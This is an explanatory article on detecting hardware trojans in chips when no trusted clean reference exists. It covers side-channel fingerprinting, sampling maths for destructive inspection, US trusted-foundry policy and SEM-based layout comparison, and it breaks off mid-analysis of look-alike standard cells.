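# The golden reference problem in hardware trojan detection

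## What is a golden reference, and why do trojan tests need one?

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to the circuitry of a computer chip. Someone with access to the chip's design or manufacture adds, removes or alters components. The altered chip can then leak an encryption key, give an intruder control of the machine, or fail on a chosen date. The change is permanent, and no software update can remove it.

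Most methods of finding a trojan compare the suspect chip with a golden reference, which is something believed to be clean, and look for differences. The reference can be another chip (a golden chip), a design file, a simulation or a list of correct outputs. If it contains the same trojan, the comparison won't reveal it. This is a problem for chip buyers because the obvious source of a clean chip is the factory that makes them, which is often the party the buyer distrusts.

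### From design to silicon

A chip begins as a written specification of what it should do. Engineers turn the specification into code in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language but describes circuits. Design software translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates (small circuits for basic operations such as AND and NOT) and the connections between them. Most of the gates come from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made gates and storage elements that a layout repeats many thousands of times. More software then places the cells, routes the wires and writes the layout file, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually in a format called GDSII.

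The design then usually leaves the company that made it, because most design houses no longer own an advanced factory (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*). They send the layout file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips from customers' designs. The foundry converts the layout into masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer. It uses the masks to build transistors and wiring on a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many copies of the chip. Technicians probe the wafer electrically, cut it into separate dies, seal each die in a package and test it again.

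The foundry can intervene at any step after it receives the file. An employee can edit the layout before the masks are made, or alter the masks themselves. A process engineer can change the doping, the added impurities that determine how a transistor conducts, without altering any visible shape. *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection* (Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, 2010) adds a cruder route: replacing genuine chips with trojaned ones in transit. None of this requires the whole factory to cooperate. According to Dorschel and colleagues, one person with access to the files can replace a standard cell with a different cell from the same library, and the normal production line will build the change into the chip.

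A foundry can also choose its target well. Shakya, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* that it has every layer of the design and can work back from the layout to the circuit. It usually has room for a trojan too, because automatic placement tools leave plenty of the chip's area unused, according to Jin and Makris (2008) in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*.

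Researchers disagree about which stages of chip production an attacker can reach. Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby (2011), in *Hardware Trojans*, a literature review for the Australian defence department's research organisation, cite a classification that treats the specification, the testing of packaged chips and the period of use as safe. They are sceptical, because a hostile party could in principle reach any stage, for example by fitting a trojan to a finished chip during testing or delivery. They also explain that a country like Australia cannot avoid the risk by keeping design and manufacture at home, because this is feasible only for the smallest custom chips. The remaining option is to check the chips when they come back from abroad.

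### Triggers and payloads

Most trojans have two parts. The trigger is a circuit that responds to some rare condition, and the payload is the circuit that does the harm once the trigger fires. In an example from Jin and Makris, the trigger monitors two signals inside a processor, a control signal and the interrupt signal for undefined instructions. When both are at a low voltage, the payload inverts a third signal that selects which data go onto an internal bus, and the computation continues with the wrong data. Software from a good compiler rarely produces that condition. An attacker can make the trigger fire even less often by adding a k-bit counter, so that the condition must occur 2^k times first, or about a million times with 20 bits.

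Beaumont and colleagues describe trojans triggered by a particular address on a bus, a string typed at the keyboard, the chip's temperature or a radio signal. Some trojans have no trigger and constantly leak data or wear the chip out early. The circuits can be very small. One backdoor in the review used 1,341 gates to give an attacker a full login to the machine, and a circuit designed to leak secrets through the chip's power consumption used fewer than 50.

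### Why factory tests pass a trojaned chip

Every foundry tests its chips for defects, not trojans. Test software takes the netlist, lists the faults that could occur at each point (such as a wire stuck at zero or a signal that arrives late) and works out input patterns that would expose them. The tester applies these patterns and compares the chip's outputs with the outputs expected from the netlist. Those expected outputs are a golden reference, so ordinary factory testing already depends on one.

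These patterns can miss a trojan because they exercise the designer's circuit, which doesn't include it. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar stress that even 100% coverage of every type of manufacturing fault gives no guarantee about trojans. Tests also use only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns. For a small encryption circuit, Jin and Makris obtained what they count as full coverage from 163 patterns. The circuit's 64-bit data input allows 2^64 values, about 1.8 × 10^19. Trying them all with a single encryption key would take nearly 600 years at a billion per second.

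A trigger that depends on a sequence of events is even harder to activate in testing, because the tester must find the right inputs in the right order. Beaumont and colleagues report one that combined certain keystrokes with certain time intervals; its designers estimated that setting it off reliably would take around 3 × 10^35 years of testing. Even an exhaustive test of the outputs would miss some payloads, such as one that sends out a key by radio and leaves the ordinary outputs unchanged.

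### Why a measurement needs an expected value

A dormant trojan's transistors still draw a little current, and its connections put extra load on the wires they tap, which slows the signals on those wires. A side channel is a physical quantity that reveals a chip's activity, such as supply current, signal delay or electromagnetic emission. A tester who measures side channels may be able to find a trojan without triggering it.

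Suppose a chip draws 1.003 amperes while it runs a test program. That reading is useful only if the tester knows what a clean chip would draw running the same program at the same temperature. If a clean chip would draw 1.000 amperes, the extra three milliamperes might come from a trojan or from process variation, the natural differences between chips made from the same design and between regions of one chip. These differences are large compared with the effects of most trojans. Jin and Makris let the delay parameters in their simulations vary by up to 7.5% in either direction, which they regarded as roughly the upper bound for manufacturing at the time.

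Tehranipoor and Koushanfar separate a power measurement into four parts, which one can write as a sum:

measured power = C + N + V + T

Here C is the consumption that all clean chips share for a given input, N is measurement noise, V is the effect of process variation on this particular chip, and T is the trojan's contribution, which is zero in a clean chip. Averaging repeated measurements reduces N but not V, because a chip that came out slightly fast or leaky stays that way. The tester sees only the total, so they must already know C and the normal range of V to infer anything about T.

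Both of those are facts about clean chips, so the expected value has to be a range, and someone has to decide how wide to make it. A narrow range produces more false positives, where the test flags clean chips as trojaned, while a wide one produces more false negatives, where trojaned chips pass. A trojan whose contribution is small compared with V can fall within any range wide enough to accept ordinary clean chips, unless the tester finds a feature of the signal that hardly varies among clean chips.

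### Fingerprinting a family of chips

*Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) presented the field's founding method, an attempt to learn C and V from real chips (integrated circuits, or ICs). The idea came from side-channel cryptanalysis, in which an attacker recovers a secret key by studying a device's power consumption or emissions.

1. The tester takes a few chips from a batch, applies the same input patterns to each and records the power consumption or another side channel, with enough repetitions to average out the measurement noise.
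2. From these recordings the tester computes a fingerprint, a statistical summary of the typical signal and of how far individual chips depart from it.
3. A laboratory takes the same few chips apart and checks that they contain only what the design calls for.
4. The tester applies the same patterns to all the other chips and runs a statistical test against the fingerprint. A chip that falls outside the expected range is suspect.

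Measurement has to come before inspection because inspection destroys the chips. If the laboratory finds a trojan in any of them, the fingerprint can't be used and the whole batch is suspect. If it finds none, the destroyed chips count as golden chips, and their recorded measurements serve as the reference. The scheme is appealing because only a few chips need the slow, expensive inspection, and the rest can be tested quickly without damage.

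The evidence for the method came from simulation. The researchers added simple trojans to circuits for RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. One trojan was a counter that disabled the chip after a set number of steps. Another was a comparator that altered the computation when a particular value appeared on a bus or in a register. Jin and Makris report that the trojans ranged in size from 0.01% to 1.4% of the main circuit's area, and that the researchers imitated process variation by randomly changing the cell libraries, at three different settings.

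Comparing the power signals directly failed because the trojans' share of the total was too small. The researchers then applied the Karhunen-Loève expansion, which rewrites each power recording as a weighted sum of basic waveforms. The analyst derives these waveforms from the clean chips and ranks them by how much of the chips' variation each one accounts for. Process variation shows up mainly in the top-ranked waveforms. Clean chips barely differ in the lower-ranked ones, so a trojan that contributes to one of those can stand out even though its total consumption is tiny. Using this kind of processing, Agrawal and colleagues detected trojans about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of the main circuit.

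That was a striking result for a first attempt, but a ten-thousandth of a chip with 100 million transistors is still 10,000 transistors. The login backdoor of 1,341 gates would need only about half that many, at four transistors per simple gate. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that finding smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require designers to change how they design the chips. Jin and Makris judged that the method works when the trojan is fairly large and process variation is fairly low, and that newer manufacturing processes were making trojans smaller and variation greater.

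The simulation also left out the third step of the procedure, confirming that the fingerprinted chips are clean, on which everything else depends. Researchers who simulate a chip already know it is clean because they wrote it. The results are evidence of how well a fingerprint separates clean chips from trojaned ones, but they don't show how a buyer would get clean chips to fingerprint.

Jin and Makris kept the same procedure but measured signal delay instead of power. They reasoned that a trojan too small to affect a whole chip's power consumption may still noticeably slow the one path it sits on. They simulated 990 clean copies of an encryption circuit and 800 trojaned ones, and collected 10,432 path delays from each. They sorted the delays into 64 groups, reduced each group to three coordinates, and drew the smallest convex shape that contained all the clean chips' points. A chip whose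 point lay far outside the shape in any group counted as trojaned. In these tests, detection depended more on how a trojan connected to the circuit than on its size. The method caught every trojan that altered a signal inside the circuit, including comparators that took up only 0.13% of its area. It did less well on a counter almost six times as large, which altered no signal and only added load to the wire it tapped.

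Jin and Makris say that their finer fingerprint needed more genuine chips than the power method did, and their procedure uses reverse engineering to confirm that the sampled chips are genuine. A more sensitive test of this type therefore depends more on the supply of chips that someone has confirmed to be clean.

### Four kinds of reference

Fingerprinting uses more than one golden reference. The tester compares most of the batch with a few golden chips, which are considered golden because an analyst compared their layers with the design in a laboratory. The design file is therefore a golden reference too. Other methods use no physical reference chip and start from a file, a simulation or a set of outputs, but some person or organisation still has to vouch for that starting point.

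| Golden reference | What the tester compares with it | Who has to vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| A physical chip | Side-channel measurements of the suspect chip | The laboratory that inspected it, or the factory that made it |
| A design file (netlist or layout) | Images of the suspect chip's layers | The designer, along with the suppliers of design software and of any purchased circuit blocks |
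| A simulated fingerprint | Side-channel measurements of the suspect chip | The designer for the netlist, and whoever supplied the data on how the manufactured transistors behave |
| Specified outputs | Outputs of the suspect chip | Whoever wrote the specification or computed the correct answers |

Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe a current-based method by Wang and colleagues that can identify golden chips without taking any apart. The tester picks several chips at random and runs the full set of patterns on each. If the results agree within the normal range of variation, the tester declares the chips clean. The method relies on Wang and colleagues' assumption that the attacker has put trojans in only some of the chips. If the foundry altered the mask, every chip has the trojan, so the results agree and the tester wrongly declares the chips clean.

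Many later methods have also depended on references. Shakya and colleagues found that most, if not all, side-channel techniques required a golden model that might not be available. Nine years later, *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) reports that most electromagnetic methods still need golden reference data or labelled training examples, and that a manufacturing chain spread over many companies may have no trusted baseline to supply them. Many researchers now offer methods they call golden-free, which usually means that the methods need no golden chip. They may still rely on a trusted design file, simulation or set of outputs.

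### Whom the tester trusts

Which of these references a buyer can use depends on who might be hostile. Shakya and colleagues consider three parties: the vendor of ready-made circuit blocks, the developer who assembles the whole design, and the foundry. Each may be trustworthy or not, which gives seven combinations with at least one suspect. Research on golden references mostly assumes a trusted design and an untrusted foundry. Dorschel and colleagues explicitly assume that the design is free of trojans when it leaves the design house, so they do not consider disloyal employees there, corrupted design software or malicious blocks bought from outside.

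The assumption is convenient because the design house can use its own copy of the layout file, which the foundry cannot alter, as a reference for checking the returned chips. But it is also somewhat optimistic. Shakya and colleagues think most trusted design houses have to rely on untrusted circuit blocks as well as untrusted foundries, and a trojan inside a purchased block would already be in the reference file.

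Researchers usually have to assume limits on what the foundry can do, too. Dorschel and colleagues hold that no practical defence exists against a foundry that can change anything, from the doping of single transistors to whole regions of the layout. They therefore study an attacker who can only replace one standard cell with another from the same library. A reported success against this attacker is evidence only about cell replacements, and a foundry with full control of its process can make other changes.

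If the designer is suspect as well, most of the references are unreliable. A trojan in the netlist passes into the layout file, any simulation based on the netlist and every chip the foundry makes. A chip compared with any of these will match, because both contain the trojan. The buyer then needs a reference from outside the design house, such as an independent examination of the design or correct outputs that someone else has computed.

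Anyone who buys chips off the shelf is in this position. Shakya and colleagues classify such buyers as facing three untrusted parties at once. According to *COVERT* (2026), existing detection methods assume at least one of three things: a golden design, a full view of the chip's internals, or the freedom to modify the design to make it easier to check. The buyer of a finished commercial processor has none of these.

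## Where could a clean chip come from if the manufacturer is distrusted?

A buyer who distrusts the foundry can try to get a golden chip by testing the foundry's chips until some seem clean, taking a sample apart, having another foundry make the same design, or making it on older equipment the buyer controls. Taking chips apart gives the strongest evidence, but it destroys them, and how much it proves about the rest of the order depends on how many chips the attacker altered.

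### Why passing tests doesn't make a chip golden

Tehranipoor and Koushanfar mention exhaustive testing of a few randomly chosen dies as one way to identify golden ones. Trying every input pattern would take centuries even for a small encryption circuit. Most chips also have memory, so their response depends on what they did before. A complete test of a block with m inputs and s storage elements therefore has to cover up to 2^(m+s) combinations of input and internal state, which is about 3 × 10^79 for a small block with 64 inputs and 200 storage elements.

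The count also leaves out storage the attacker added, such as a trojan's counter, because the tester works from the netlist. Even in a tiny design, a tester could try every listed combination without meeting the trigger condition often enough to fill the counter.

A chip that is called golden because it passed testing has been shown to behave correctly only on the inputs that someone tried. Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine (2017) write in *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification* that reverse engineering is the only technique that offers high confidence, but that a buyer can afford it for only a few devices.

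### Does the trojan affect every chip or only some?

A foundry normally prints all copies of a chip through one set of masks, so a trojan added to a mask ends up in every chip. This is the easiest attack, but any chip the buyer takes apart will contain the evidence. An attacker can lower the risk of being caught by infecting fewer chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a foundry that makes a batch of at least 100 chips for bank login cards and uses a separate mask to put a trojan in a few of them. The foundry doesn't have to keep track of the infected chips, because the trojan can later act in all of them without a manual trigger.

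An attacker can infect only some of the chips for less than the cost of a separate mask. One mask often carries several copies of a small chip, so altering one copy in ten infects a tenth of the chips on every wafer. Someone who swaps chips in transit can choose how many to replace.

*TPAD* (2015), which proposes a chip architecture for preventing and detecting trojans, also allows for changes to all the chips or only a sample. Lecomte and colleagues, however, consider infecting a single device unrealistic given how chips are now produced and used, so their method checks the integrity of a whole production lot. They may be right about a single device, but an attacker can also infect one wafer or one position on the mask.

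Both positions are assumptions about attackers, not findings from known attacks. The attacker's aim probably matters most. Someone who wants to reach one ministry's computers can't easily tell at the factory which chips will end up there, so they have reason to infect them all. Infecting a handful of chips can be enough for someone who wants access to a few bank accounts, no matter whose.

### How many chips to take apart

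Suppose a fraction f of a large lot contains the trojan and the buyer picks n chips at random. Each chip is clean with probability 1 − f, so the probability that all n are clean, and that the sample misses the trojan, is:

(1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of a large batch of chips is infected, a random sample of n chips contains no infected chip with probability (1 − f)^n. For 95% confidence that the sample includes at least one, this probability has to be at most 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f). The buyer needs to inspect 29 chips if the attacker infected 10% of them, and 299 if the attacker infected 1%. When f is small, n is approximately 3/f.

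The 95% is the probability that a sample of 299 would include at least one chip with the trojan if 1% of the chips contained it, not the probability that the lot is clean. The attacker may have infected fewer. If 500 chips in a lot of 100,000 contained the trojan, a sample of that size would miss them all about 22% of the time.

In a small lot, each chip that the buyer removes changes the odds for the next one. If D of the N chips contain the trojan, the probability of missing it is given by the hypergeometric formula:

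C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. For a batch of 100 chips with 10 infected, the buyer needs to inspect 25 chips instead of 29. If only one chip is infected, the buyer has to take apart 95, which leaves five to use. The formula for large lots gives 299 in that case, about three times the size of the batch.

Inspection can fail too. Let b be the probability that the laboratory overlooks the trojan in an infected chip. Each chip in the sample then reveals the trojan with probability f(1 − b), and the probability of missing it altogether becomes:

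(1 − f(1 − b))^n

For a small lot, the buyer averages b^k over the possible numbers k of infected chips in the sample, weighting each value by the hypergeometric probability of that k. The table gives the sample sizes for large lots at 95% confidence.

| Share of chips infected (f) | Laboratory never misses (b = 0) | Misses half (b = 0.5) | Misses nine in ten (b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 | 29 |
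| 50% | 5 | 11 | 59 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

If the attacker altered the mask, so that every chip carries the trojan (f = 1), and the laboratory never misses it (b = 0), the probability of missing the trojan is zero after one chip. If the laboratory can't see the change (b = 1), the probability stays at 1 for any n, even if the buyer destroys the whole lot.

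The formula also overstates the chance of detection because it treats each inspection as an independent chance to notice the trojan. An imaging method that can't show a change in doping will miss that change on every chip. Suppose a laboratory always recognises nine of the ten kinds of trojan that an attacker is equally likely to use, and never recognises the other one. Its average miss rate is 10%. If every chip is infected, the formula puts the chance of missing the trojan after three inspections at one in a thousand, but the true figure is still one in ten. Inspecting more chips the same way won't reduce it, so the buyer needs a different inspection method.

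A buyer who wants to clear a whole lot by inspection alone must inspect a large sample. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar warn that destructive inspection can't guarantee the remaining chips if the attacker infected only some. IC fingerprinting needs only a few clean chips, because side-channel tests then check the others. Selective infection helps this method, since a mostly clean lot contains genuine chips to use as references.

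A chip that passes inspection may still contain a trojan. If a fraction f of the lot is infected and inspection misses a trojan with probability b, the infected share of the chips that pass is fb / (1 − f + fb). With f = 10% and b = 20%, that is about 2%. If the attacker altered the mask, every chip in the lot is infected, so any chip that passes is infected too.

### What is left after the inspection

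The laboratory inspects a chip by removing its layers one by one and imaging each. This destroys the chip, so only the tester's earlier measurements remain. If the tester later wants to try new input patterns, another temperature or a better probe, the laboratory has to inspect and destroy more chips. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) cites the expense of reverse engineering as a reason golden chips aren't always feasible.

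### Random selection and custody

The sampling formulas assume that every chip is equally likely to end up in the sample. A foundry that can predict or influence the choice can break this assumption by supplying clean chips for inspection and trojaned ones for use. The buyer should therefore receive the complete order before drawing the sample, and should pick serial numbers with a random source that the foundry can't predict. Taking the top tray isn't enough, because trojaned chips may be grouped together. If an attacker altered five wafers out of fifty and all 29 inspected chips come from one wafer, the sample will miss the trojan nine times out of ten.

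After the sample is drawn, nobody must be able to swap the chips. The laboratory has to destroy the same chips that the tester measured. Otherwise the fingerprint and the evidence that the chip is clean will come from different chips. The rest of the lot needs guarding until installation. Replacements for defective parts and all later orders need their own samples, since the foundry can change its masks between orders. The buyer also has to trust the laboratory, because an analyst who deliberately overlooks a trojan has the same effect as a miss rate of 100%.

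### A second foundry

A buyer could have a different foundry make the golden chip, but *LASCA* (2020), a paper on detecting trojans from signal delays, gives three reasons why this rarely works. Only one or a few foundries offer the most advanced processes, and the buyer may trust none of them. Even if a trusted one exists, a small production run usually costs too much. Foundries' processes also differ so much that a golden chip from one can't be used to judge chips from another.

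Even a buyer with unlimited money would face that last difficulty, because a clean chip's normal side-channel signal and its variation both depend on the manufacturing process. Designers usually also have to redo the layout with the second foundry's standard cells, so images of the two chips won't match. The buyer can still compare the two chips' outputs, which should be identical. A mismatch would show that something is wrong with at least one chip, but a dormant trojan wouldn't cause a mismatch.

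It is also unclear why a buyer with access to a trusted foundry would need the distrusted one. If the trusted foundry can make the design fast enough and in large enough numbers, the buyer can use its chips. A golden run makes sense only if the trusted foundry can make a few chips but not the whole order. Even then, the trusted foundry would have to use nearly the same process as the distrusted one.

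### An older process under the buyer's control

The US Department of Defense has its own small foundry. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), the department's centre for chip technology and supply, has run it since 2003 to make parts that weapon systems still need but companies no longer sell. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Hotline Allegations Concerning the Defense Microelectronics Activity* (2020), the foundry produced five lots of wafers for defence customers between January 2014 and June 2019 and cost $32.4 million to run over that time, or about $6.5 million a lot. DMEA met 882 of 908 defence requests without using it, and the auditors asked the department to assess whether it still needed the foundry.

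Even this foundry isn't entirely under the department's control, because DMEA buys its masks from a commercial company. Someone at that company could alter a mask, and DMEA would have to check each mask against the design to notice.

An owner may have good reason to trust a chip made on an older process, but that chip can't be the side-channel reference for an advanced one, for the same reason that a second foundry's chip can't. It can only replace the advanced chip, and it would be much slower. *The U.S. Defense Department's New Thinking on Microelectronics Security* (Porter, 2019) puts the gain in performance between the 130-nanometre and 10-nanometre generations at five to ten times. Building an up-to-date government factory doesn't look realistic either. *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (National Academies, 2024) advises against a government-owned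 plant that would make chips only for defence. It concludes that neither the department nor its suppliers could maintain state-of-the-art factories to make the many kinds of chip that the department orders in small numbers.

### The US Trusted Foundry programme

The department's main answer has been to vet commercial factories. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, reports that the Trusted Foundry programme began in 2004 with an annual contract for access to IBM's advanced production. The department then accredited other companies, which needed security clearances for their buildings and staff, among other requirements. By August 2014 it had 64 trusted suppliers, but only IBM offered leading-edge technology that met its needs. Two months later IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned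 company based in the US.

The accredited technology has stayed well behind the commercial frontier. Merritt (2017), in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, reported that the government's one trusted factory could make nothing finer than 32 nanometres. GlobalFoundries received accreditation for its 12-nanometre process in March 2023, when the department had no plan to accredit anything more advanced, according to Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*. Congress requested this review by 27 experts, led by Coleman, then chief scientist of the US Air Force.

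The gap may be closing. Intel (2026) announced in July that it had completed a development programme in which defence contractors made prototypes on its leading-edge 18A process. Another programme, Secure Enclave, is meant to produce such chips for the government in large numbers.

Accredited chips may still not be clean, even if they are made with newer technology. DMEA accredits designers, mask makers, foundries, packaging companies and test houses. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust in terms of the integrity of the people and processes involved, and says that trusted sources will prevent tampering. Coleman and the panel found that the programme mainly protects secrets. It relies on good commercial practice to keep the chips free of alterations and does not verify that this works. They wrote that it is "reasonable to assume (but impossible to prove)" that cleared staff haven't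 subverted the process. A chip from an accredited foundry is therefore golden only in the sense that the government has vetted the people who made it.

### From trusted suppliers to evidence

By 2019 senior Pentagon officials were criticising the programme openly. Porter, then Deputy Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, called the model outdated and argued that the department should use data to decide how far to trust a chip, wherever it comes from. In 2020 another official, Mark Lewis, said the model had failed. According to DefenceTalk, he complained that trusted foundries were in some cases two generations behind commercial ones and that the model carried a risk from insiders.

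The proposed replacement was "quantifiable assurance". Foundries already record extensive data to control quality, and the department would analyse these records for signs of tampering, such as an unexplained production delay or a lot that the foundry treated differently from others. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that the department had missed a legal deadline of January 2021 for the necessary standards. A year later Coleman and the panel still regarded the method as a prototype. They also objected to its name, because they thought assurance can't be quantified, and recommended using the method together with trusted foundries.

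Quantifiable assurance relies on data that the foundry supplies, which is a weakness for a buyer who distrusts it. The data can help expose a rogue employee or an outside intruder, but a hostile foundry can falsify it.

Coleman and the panel rated mask making and wafer fabrication as the least vulnerable parts of an advanced chip's life, because an adversary would find it extremely difficult to make a change there without detection. They saw more risk in design, packaging and testing. Their view seriously challenges the usual assumption in research on golden references, although it is a consensus of experts and not an experimental result. It also seems to depend on the foundry running its own checks honestly, which a buyer can't assume of a hostile state's factory.

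Current US policy combines supplier vetting with evidence. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) requires custom chips for critical systems to come from a DMEA-accredited supplier. If none is available, the head of the military service or agency concerned must approve the purchase. The department's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) lists three acceptable approaches for chips in general: accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance", and other risk-based methods that the head of the service or agency has approved.

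Evidence-based assurance means a reasoned evaluation of data, including test results. The scheme is slightly circular, because DMEA accredits suppliers based on such evidence, and using an accredited supplier then counts as evidence. The 2025 instruction doesn't require comparing a chip with a known clean one.

The National Security Agency (NSA) gives more detailed advice in its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, which sets three levels of assurance according to how much a system's failure or subversion would harm the country and how critical the chip is to that system. On August 25, 2026, the agency added two reports on custom chips. As described in IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, one catalogues threats in 18 categories, including design software and purchased circuit blocks. The other recommends protections for the first level, which covers systems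 whose failure could reduce the government's capabilities. Reports on the other two levels are to follow.

Rambus, which sells security circuitry for chips, summarises the recommendations in Design & Reuse's *Beyond Trusted*. Programmes must still use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and they should carry out additional validation if any part of design or manufacture takes place outside the accredited process. A programme that uses an unaccredited foundry therefore needs a reference to validate its chips against, and the one it is most likely to have already is its own design file.

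## Can the design file replace the clean chip?

A buyer who designed the chip can check it against their own copy of the layout file instead of a clean chip. A laboratory takes a manufactured chip apart, photographs its circuitry and compares the photographs with the file. Researchers who tried this on real chips found most of the changes they were looking for. However, some cells with opposite functions look the same in the photographs, and the comparison can't reveal a trojan that was already in the file.

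The share of trojans that this check overlooks is the miss rate b in the sampling formulas.

### How layout comparison works

In 2023 Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four complete chips with their layout files, in a study called *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They worked in five steps:

1. **Expose the cells.** The transistors lie at the bottom of the chip, beneath the wiring, so the laboratory works from the back. It mills away most of the silicon and dissolves more with a chemical, choline hydroxide, until the cells are visible.
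2. **Photograph them.** A scanning electron microscope, which forms an image by sweeping a beam of electrons across the surface, takes thousands of overlapping pictures. Software stitches them together.
3. **Align the picture with the file.** A program reads the position and type of every standard cell from the layout file and finds the same spot in the picture. It has to flip the picture, because the view from the back is a mirror image, and correct a slight distortion left by the stitching.
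4. **Cut out each cell.** Every small image now carries the name of the cell type that the file lists at that position.
5. **Compare each cell with its claimed type.** An analyst examines any cell that doesn't fit.

The last step tests filler cells and working cells differently. Fillers are blank cells that occupy the gaps between working cells. Working cells contain vias, small vertical connections between layers that appear as bright dots. If the program finds vias where the file lists a filler, someone may have added logic there. For working cells, the program compares each image with a template, a reference picture of that cell type. If the result isn't clear enough, it then compares the pattern of vias.

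The layout file gives the position and type of each cell, but not the templates. According to Dorschel and colleagues, the program used the first example of each type that it found on the chip under inspection as the template, so part of the reference came from the suspect chip itself. This does little harm if a type appears thousands of times and the attacker changed a few copies. If a type appears only once, the template and the cell are the same image, so they will always match.

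X-ray imaging could avoid destroying the chip, but so far the sharpest X-ray methods need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator.

### Matching a layout and recovering a netlist

Layout comparison checks only whether each cell is the type that the file lists. Full reverse engineering aims to recover the circuit itself. The University of Florida lecture *IC Reverse Engineering* (2021) divides the work into five stages: removing the package, delayering, imaging, annotating the images and extracting a netlist. The analyst has to identify every gate and trace every wire through all the metal layers above the gates.

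The analyst can compare a recovered netlist with the designer's netlist, which is a more thorough version of the same check against a file. The analyst can also study what the recovered circuit does, which could expose a trojan that the file also contains.

Puschner and colleagues photographed only the layer that contains the cells. This saves a great deal of work but leaves the upper wiring unchecked, so a foundry could reroute a wire without changing any cell and go undetected. Photographing every layer would catch most such changes. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues write that such photographs usually reveal extra transistors and metal wires very reliably.

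### A blind test on four real chips

Moos had designed the four chips during his doctoral research and had them made in 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes (smaller numbers mean newer processes with finer features). Nobody could add a trojan to the finished chips. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that Moos instead changed the layout files so that they no longer matched the chips. The analysts, called the "blue team", didn't know what he had changed or where.

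Each altered file contained ten changes at random positions, according to the record of the published data, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (2022). Four imitated added logic by listing a filler where the chip had a working cell. The other six imitated replaced logic by listing a different working cell of the same size. Together the 40 changes affected about one cell in 85,000.

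| Process | Cells checked | Added cells found | False alarms | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 4 | 6 of 6 | 11 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 17 | 3 of 6 | 343 | about 36 hours |

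The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell. The three it missed were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Added cells are easier to spot because a filler cell looks quite different from a working cell, whereas a replacement may differ from the original by only a few dots.

The team also had 517 false alarms, about 13 for every real change. That is tolerable, since an analyst can look at each flagged cell and dismiss most of them. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expect a clean room and a microscope built for chip imaging to help.

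Puschner and colleagues conclude that the method can be scaled up to large chips, but this would take a long time. They examined just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At the same speed, a chip of 100 square millimetres would occupy one microscope for about five months. At the same error rate, a chip with 100 million cells would produce about 25,000 false alarms for an analyst to check. A well-funded laboratory with several microscopes could manage this for a few chips.

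The miss rate is less certain than it looks in the table, because each chip had only six replaced cells. A method that missed 39% of replaced cells would still find all six on a chip about one time in 20.

A trojan that needs several replacements is easier to find than a single changed cell. If the laboratory misses each replaced cell half the time, and the misses are independent, a trojan with three replaced cells escapes detection one time in eight. But the red team chose its changes at random, and a real attacker would look for the replacements that are hardest to see.

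### Different cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images to find out how much such an attacker could gain and why the 28-nanometre chip had been so difficult. A better microscope would solve the problem if the images were poor, but it might not if different cells in the library actually look alike.

They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For every cell type, they took 50 examples from the chip, lined them up and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. This removed most of the dust and noise, because stray bright spots rarely appear in the same position across examples. They checked the resulting patterns by eye, and fewer than 10% needed correction.

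They then laid the patterns of two cell types over each other and computed a score:

similarity = matching vias / all vias in the two cells

Two vias match if they lie within half of the process's minimum feature spacing. In one example, two versions of an OR gate had 16 vias in total, of which 12 matched, for a score of 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical. The researchers compared only cells of the same width, since others wouldn't fit the space. They also left out pairs with the same function, since swapping those would gain an attacker nothing.

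| Process | Average similarity | Pairs with a score of 1 | Cells in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | XOR and XNOR |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 (highest score 0.97) | none |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | tie-high and tie-low |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | four inverter–buffer pairs, one XOR–XNOR pair |

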